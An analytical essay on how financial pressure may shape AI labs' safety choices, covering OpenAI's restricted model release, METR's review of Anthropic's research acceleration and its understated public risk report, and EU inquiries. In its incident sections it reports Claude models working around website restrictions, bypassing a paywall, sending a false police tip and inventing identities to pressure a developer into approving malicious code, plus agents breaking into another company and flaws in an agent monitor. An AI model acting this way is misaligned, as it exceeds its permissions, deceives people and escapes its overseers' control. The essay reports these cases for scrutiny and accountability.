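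OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices, which cited security grounds. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI gave around 20 government-approved companies access to the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

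Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it wasn't its preferred way to release models. The government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. A Commerce Department center tested the model (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the White House then cleared it for release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives July 9 as the general launch date.

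The limit therefore lasted 13 days. If a full launch would have added 10% to revenue of $50 billion a year, the rate OpenAI reached in September, the delay cost about $180 million. That is a tiny fraction of the more than $665 billion OpenAI has committed to spend. OpenAI could afford a short delay, but the episode is poor evidence that it would choose to delay a release.

Anthropic took a bigger financial risk when it refused the US military's terms. It lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. The refusal came in the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so a simple desire for money can't explain both decisions. But the refusal also attracted customers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

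*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that markets reward only the restraint that customers can see. SaferAI, a group that grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's valuation kept rising. If the argument is right, financial pressure should do the most damage to decisions that outsiders rarely hear about, such as whether to start training a model.

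### Calls for everyone to slow down

Labs' leaders also asked governments to help slow the whole industry. Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition, according to Axios. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In September he published an essay urging labs to "pace" their most advanced models.

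In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause, and five days later it released Fable 5. The release was consistent with the call because the company had not promised to stop alone.

A binding slowdown might help a lab with large computing bills for a while. Anthropic spends far more on computing for research than for customers, so a limit on training would free chips to serve paying customers. Rivals under the same limit would also find it harder to overtake Anthropic. But the slowdown could hurt Anthropic later, because it may need better models to earn enough to pay its bills from late 2027 onward.

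David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". He claims in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. Sacks has long opposed heavy regulation of AI, but he is right that rules can protect established companies. However, Anthropic has a lot to lose from a slowdown because its share price depends on very fast growth.

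OpenAI's pause in training after its agents broke into other companies in July is stronger evidence of restraint than any of these calls, because it delayed OpenAI's work while competitors could continue. In the remarks that Axios quotes, Altman didn't say how long the pause lasted, so it's unclear from them how far it set OpenAI back.

### Testimony from inside the labs

Amodei's warning about buying too much computing power was about solvency, and he didn't claim that computing bills would affect decisions about safety. The warning is more credible because executives rarely volunteer a danger to their own company. But he was also advertising Anthropic's prudence, since he said in the same December 2025 interview that some unnamed competitors were "YOLOing", or taking reckless risks.

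His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Bloomberg in 2026 that companies at the frontier "are just going to need access to capital". She was preparing to sell shares at the time, so she had reason to present fundraising as normal, but her remark still confirms that the company depends on investors.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models were safe. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he also promised not to bend to business or political pressure. These promises go further than the February policy, which does not require a delay if a careless rival is close. He can abandon promises made in a speech more easily than a written rule, but new shareholders who heard them will find it harder to complain about a delay.

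Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. This was a prediction, since Anthropic had been public for only two days. Employees may feel the same pressure through their own shares. NPR puts their combined stake at $232 billion, and non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

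Employees who criticize the labs mostly blame rivalry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He gave up a well-paid job to say this, which makes his account more credible. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

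Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, complained when he left in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to products, as Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports. He made the complaint before OpenAI signed its largest computing contracts, and he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

Growth may also weaken a lab's safety culture. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had at times struggled to stay safety-conscious as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he may gain if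 people trust the labs less.

None of these critics specifically blames computing contracts, but that is only weak evidence that the contracts don't matter. A researcher hears that Google will launch a model next week, but probably doesn't know when a large payment to a cloud provider is due. Finance staff would know more, but they seldom resign publicly.

Employees are also freer to speak at some labs than at others. Anthropic promised in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta was enforcing such an agreement. Fewer complaints from Meta's staff therefore wouldn't show that Meta is under less pressure.

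### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers write that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

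The signers include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they rarely agree about AI, since some want to build it as fast as possible and others want to stop. Their agreement here is therefore harder to dismiss as the view of one faction, but most of them have no inside knowledge of Anthropic. Some also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, has advised xAI.

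The center made three specific charges in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), its announcement of the statement:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.
- It dropped its promise to pause. This is true, but the signers' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic (2026) published the new policy with an explanation the same day.
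- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, so the two criticisms can both be right only if it supports some strict rules and opposes others.

The signers don't mention computing contracts. Hendrycks described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If he is right, Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they should win the race, and they would probably compete even without large computing bills.

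Anthropic answered its critics only in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. There is some evidence of such a race, because many companies modeled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's first policy. But GovAI warned that they might also copy its retreat from firm commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a possible feedback loop in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives labs more reason to loosen them further.

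## Labs' safety reports compared with outside assessments

Few of the people who signed the November statement had inside knowledge of Anthropic, but METR, the nonprofit that timed programmers working with AI, did. It had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Comparing the two versions is the most direct test so far of whether a lab plays down risk in public.

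### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build a better one sooner, progress could outrun the work of making models safe. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
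- Anthropic could "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.

A lab that doubled its pace only by hiring people or buying chips wouldn't meet the second condition, because automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the change. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling researchers' output less than doubles the pace of discovery, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally, so the pace rises with the square root of labor (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). With the same chips, researchers must do four times as much work to make discoveries twice as fast (√4 = 2). Three times as much work would raise the pace by about 73%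 (√3 ≈ 1.73). A lab could therefore truthfully report a very large gain in productivity and still be below the threshold of a doubled pace.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and models, and test its safeguards harder. These measures probably cost much less than a long launch delay, so Anthropic had only a moderate financial reason to stay below the threshold.

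### An earlier report with weak evidence

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. The company argued, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

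The miscounted answer and the overlooked possibility both made AI's contribution look smaller, but two errors in the same direction could easily be chance. Anthropic expected to revise the public report after the review, so the outside check at least improved it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's larger project ran from August 12 to October 29. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined test scores for unreleased models and data on training, staffing and the use of AI. It did not try the unreleased models itself and did not ask to, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

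METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized a company's redactions, a risk similar to the one facing an auditor who depends on a client's fees.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing between capability research and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Of the planned checks, this was the most relevant to how money affects safety. METR could have used it to test Anthropic's own rough estimate that safety gets about 6%.

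### Progress at about twice the old pace

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", whose answers a computer can grade. It relies partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model abilities. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings, reports that Anthropic's scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards.

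The result depends on how one analyzes the scores:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices about how to analyze the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

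The figure of 1.4 might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to standard tests less than other labs do. The team was not unanimous on the overall estimate, and part of its evidence remains secret.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, other factors alone would have raised it by only about 20%. But those factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest reason for the acceleration.

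In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In Cotra's fuller model, which allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, researchers would need to be roughly ten times faster to keep overall progress at double its old pace, so the staff's figure is compatible with a doubling of overall progress.

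### Public and private versions of one claim

In the public version of its 186-page August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors the same day.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor of just under 2, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". It also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

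The public statement was consistent with 1.97 but would have been equally consistent with 1.2, so a reader could not tell whether Anthropic was 1.5% short of its threshold or far from it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

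METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a lab can cross it while its current models are still fairly safe.

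Anthropic therefore understated a capability in this case, although critics more often accuse labs of exaggerating capabilities. The understatement still supports the suspicion that labs play down risk, because this capability is a danger sign.

Other parts of the August report were more candid. Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had expected little from these reports, wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing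 alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's work before publication. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of progress in training methods, possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement more than METR would like.

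Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he conceded the removals would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the removed details had commercial value and might help rivals.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A lab that described a better way to train models would help its competitors and might also speed up a dangerous race. But secrecy protects Anthropic's profits as well as the public, and a lab that cared only about profit would redact the same passages and could give the same reason. Only someone who sees the redacted material could judge whether each passage contains a trade secret.

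Anthropic has redacted less from other reviews. It could have vetoed the whole *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. In September, METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

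OpenAI also redacted parts of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of those redactions affected METR's conclusions. The GPT-5 review involved much less information about how the company does its research, so OpenAI had less to redact, and this doesn't show that it was more open than Anthropic.

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of getting it. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. If legislators kept the report secret, they could check the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

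### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR worked, so its prospectus offers a second record of the same question. The company changed its account several times in two weeks:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 14 | Public risk report | AI speeds up research by less than a factor of two |
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
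| November 2 | First amendment | It has failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two entries can both be true because the system card covers one model, while the amendment covers the company's overall pace. Anthropic said it based its decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its framework allows this because test scores show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it.

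Anthropic's expectation about future models is harder to check than a measurement would be. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them.

Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12. The decision was in the amended prospectus, but anyone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed it. Securities law may explain the difference, since it is much stricter about a prospectus than about a policy page.

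METR's investigation may also have prompted the change. METR published its findings on November 5, between the two amendments. Anthropic had probably seen a draft before then, because it had the right to make redactions. An outdated statement would have looked bad beside those findings, and more test results were arriving at the same time. The dates alone can't show which of these mattered most.

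### Why Anthropic sounded surer in public

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, so the share offering could have affected the August report. But it isn't obvious that investors would want the speedup to look small. Faster research means better models sooner, and Anthropic had advertised that in June. According to Tom's Hardware, the figures Anthropic published then included an internal test in which models went from making training code about three times faster to making it about 52 times faster in less than a year. The site noted that nobody had audited the figures.

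A lab with two audiences might stress speed to the general public and caution to safety specialists. The June and August documents fit this pattern, but they measured different things, and Anthropic also used the June essay to warn about AI that improves itself. In November it described the threshold to investors as a risk, although some may have read it as good news.

Protecting trade secrets explains the redactions better than it explains the August wording. A competitor would learn little from the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also let the private estimate become public less than three months later. Some technical secrets lose their value that fast, but this sentence contained no method to copy.

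METR's own results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, so someone could honestly guess that the number was below two. But Anthropic expressed its doubt in the private version and left it out of the public one, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

Motivated judgement may explain the wording. In the experiments on lawsuits and auditors, people with a stake read ambiguous evidence in their own favor without noticing. An employee who hopes the company is still below its threshold might think "less than two" is a fair summary of 1.97. This bias could arise without any computing contracts. No published evidence shows that anyone changed the wording because of the share sale or the contracts.

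Anthropic also chose to let METR in while preparing its offering. A company mainly interested in hiding its pace would not have given outsiders a private report that contradicted the tone of the public one. In September, while METR was still working, Amodei urged labs to let outside evaluators work inside them, and Altman supported the idea.

We know about the discrepancy only because Anthropic let METR see both versions. If a lab gives outside assessors no access, they can't find such discrepancies, so counting the known ones would make labs that allow outside review look less honest than labs that don't.

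### Incidents on real websites

Risk reports come out every few months, but people affected by an accident need to know sooner. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

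In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

During a delay like this, the lab has to discover what its model did and then decide whom to tell. Financial pressure could lengthen the first step if the lab spends too little on monitoring, and the second if it fears bad publicity. The police complaint covers both steps, so the two months don't show that Anthropic knew about the tip and kept quiet. The eleven-month gap in its classifiers suggests that slow detection is a problem at the company.

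The timing of the October report doesn't suggest concealment either. Anthropic published it 17 days before its prospectus, when bad news could have hurt the offering. It also had a strong legal reason to disclose bad news before the sale.

Bot Mutiny describes two more cases. During an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote totals from Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. Anthropic said Claude had not accessed individual voters' records. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. A government body ran that test, so commercial pressure at a lab isn't needed to explain every experiment that reaches real people.

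OpenAI disclosed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face within the month, much faster than Anthropic reported the Philadelphia tip, even though OpenAI depends more on new investment. But labs have more freedom to delay when the people affected don't know what happened. Hugging Face could have discovered the intrusion and announced it first, while the police department had no easy way to tell that a spam message came from Claude.

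METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found weaknesses in the version OpenAI had used up to July 21. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. Like Anthropic, OpenAI let outsiders look for faults and publish some of what they found.

### Questions from European regulators

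By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

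Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. For OpenAI, it would be about $1.5 billion. Either company could pay that, but losing European customers would do much more damage to a lab that needs rapid growth to cover its contracts.

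The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests like these. That argument looks weaker for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale and used a live website when it contacted the Philadelphia police, than for an unreleased model that escapes from a sealed test environment.

Both companies now under investigation had disclosed their agents' break-ins themselves. Other labs may conclude that they should disclose less, unless regulators treat concealed incidents much more harshly than reported ones.

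### Scores for safety and transparency

METR has not examined every lab in the same way, so comparisons across companies must use cruder measures. The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices on a US-style grade-point scale, with an A+ worth 4.3. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and effects on society.

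Both indexes published editions in December 2025. The table sets those scores beside each company's future obligations divided by its yearly revenue, as of late 2026:

| Company | Obligations ÷ revenue | Safety index | Transparency index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 13 | C+ (2.67) | 46 |
| OpenAI | 13 | C+ (2.31) | 35 |
| Meta | About 4 | D (1.10) | 31 |
| Google | About 2.5 | C (2.08) | 41 |
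| SpaceX (xAI) | Not comparable | D (1.17) | 14 |

In this table, transparency does not fall as financial exposure rises. The two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are the most exposed and have the best safety grades. Anthropic also ranks first on the transparency index, but Google ranks above OpenAI. Meta, which is much less exposed, scores lower than both independent labs on each measure.

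The dates weaken this comparison. Anthropic signed most of its contracts after December 2025, and the scores predate the institute's summer 2026 edition. When the experts graded the companies, OpenAI had announced a $1.4 trillion computing plan, while Anthropic's largest contracts were in the tens of billions. OpenAI was then more exposed than Anthropic, and it scored lower on both indexes. These two companies fit the suspicion, although Google and Meta don't.

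Even with perfectly timed scores, the table has too few companies to show whether exposure affects safety grades. Leaving out xAI, it compares two heavily exposed companies with two less exposed ones. If exposure had no effect and the grades were random, the two heavily exposed companies would take the top two places one time in six. Researchers normally want the probability of such a coincidence to be below one in twenty.

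The companies also differ in a dozen other ways, and with only four companies, no statistical method can isolate the effect of the contracts. Anthropic attracts customers and staff by presenting itself as careful, so it would probably publish more than Meta even if the two had identical debts. Meta has released many of its models for anyone to download, which lets outsiders study them without a detailed report.

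Adding smaller companies doesn't produce a clear pattern. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest of 13 companies, and it has no computing commitments on the scale of OpenAI's. Writer and AI21 Labs, two small firms that sell AI to businesses, came next with 72 and 66. But Midjourney, a small company that makes image software, tied with xAI for last place. Business customers may demand documentation that Midjourney's users don't need.

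The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, while spending on data centers rose sharply. The index changed its questions and its list of companies between those years, so the drop may not show that spending made labs less open. Meta's score had one of the steepest falls, from 60 to 31, although Meta was under less financial strain than the independent labs.

The two indexes also measure something different from METR's review, because experts can give a lab credit for publishing a long risk report without knowing what the private version contains. Anthropic's August report would help the company's score on either index, and the words "not yet by a factor of 2" would not lower that score.

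A better comparison would repeat METR's method at several labs, with the same access and the same rules on redaction. METR took a first step toward this in 2026 with its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about how well each company could control its agents. The four have very different finances, so heavy financial obligations evidently didn't stop a lab from taking part. But each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared, and xAI was not included. If METR returned to the same labs every year, it could check whether the gap between a lab's private and public reports widens as the lab's bills come due, which for Anthropic starts in late 2027.
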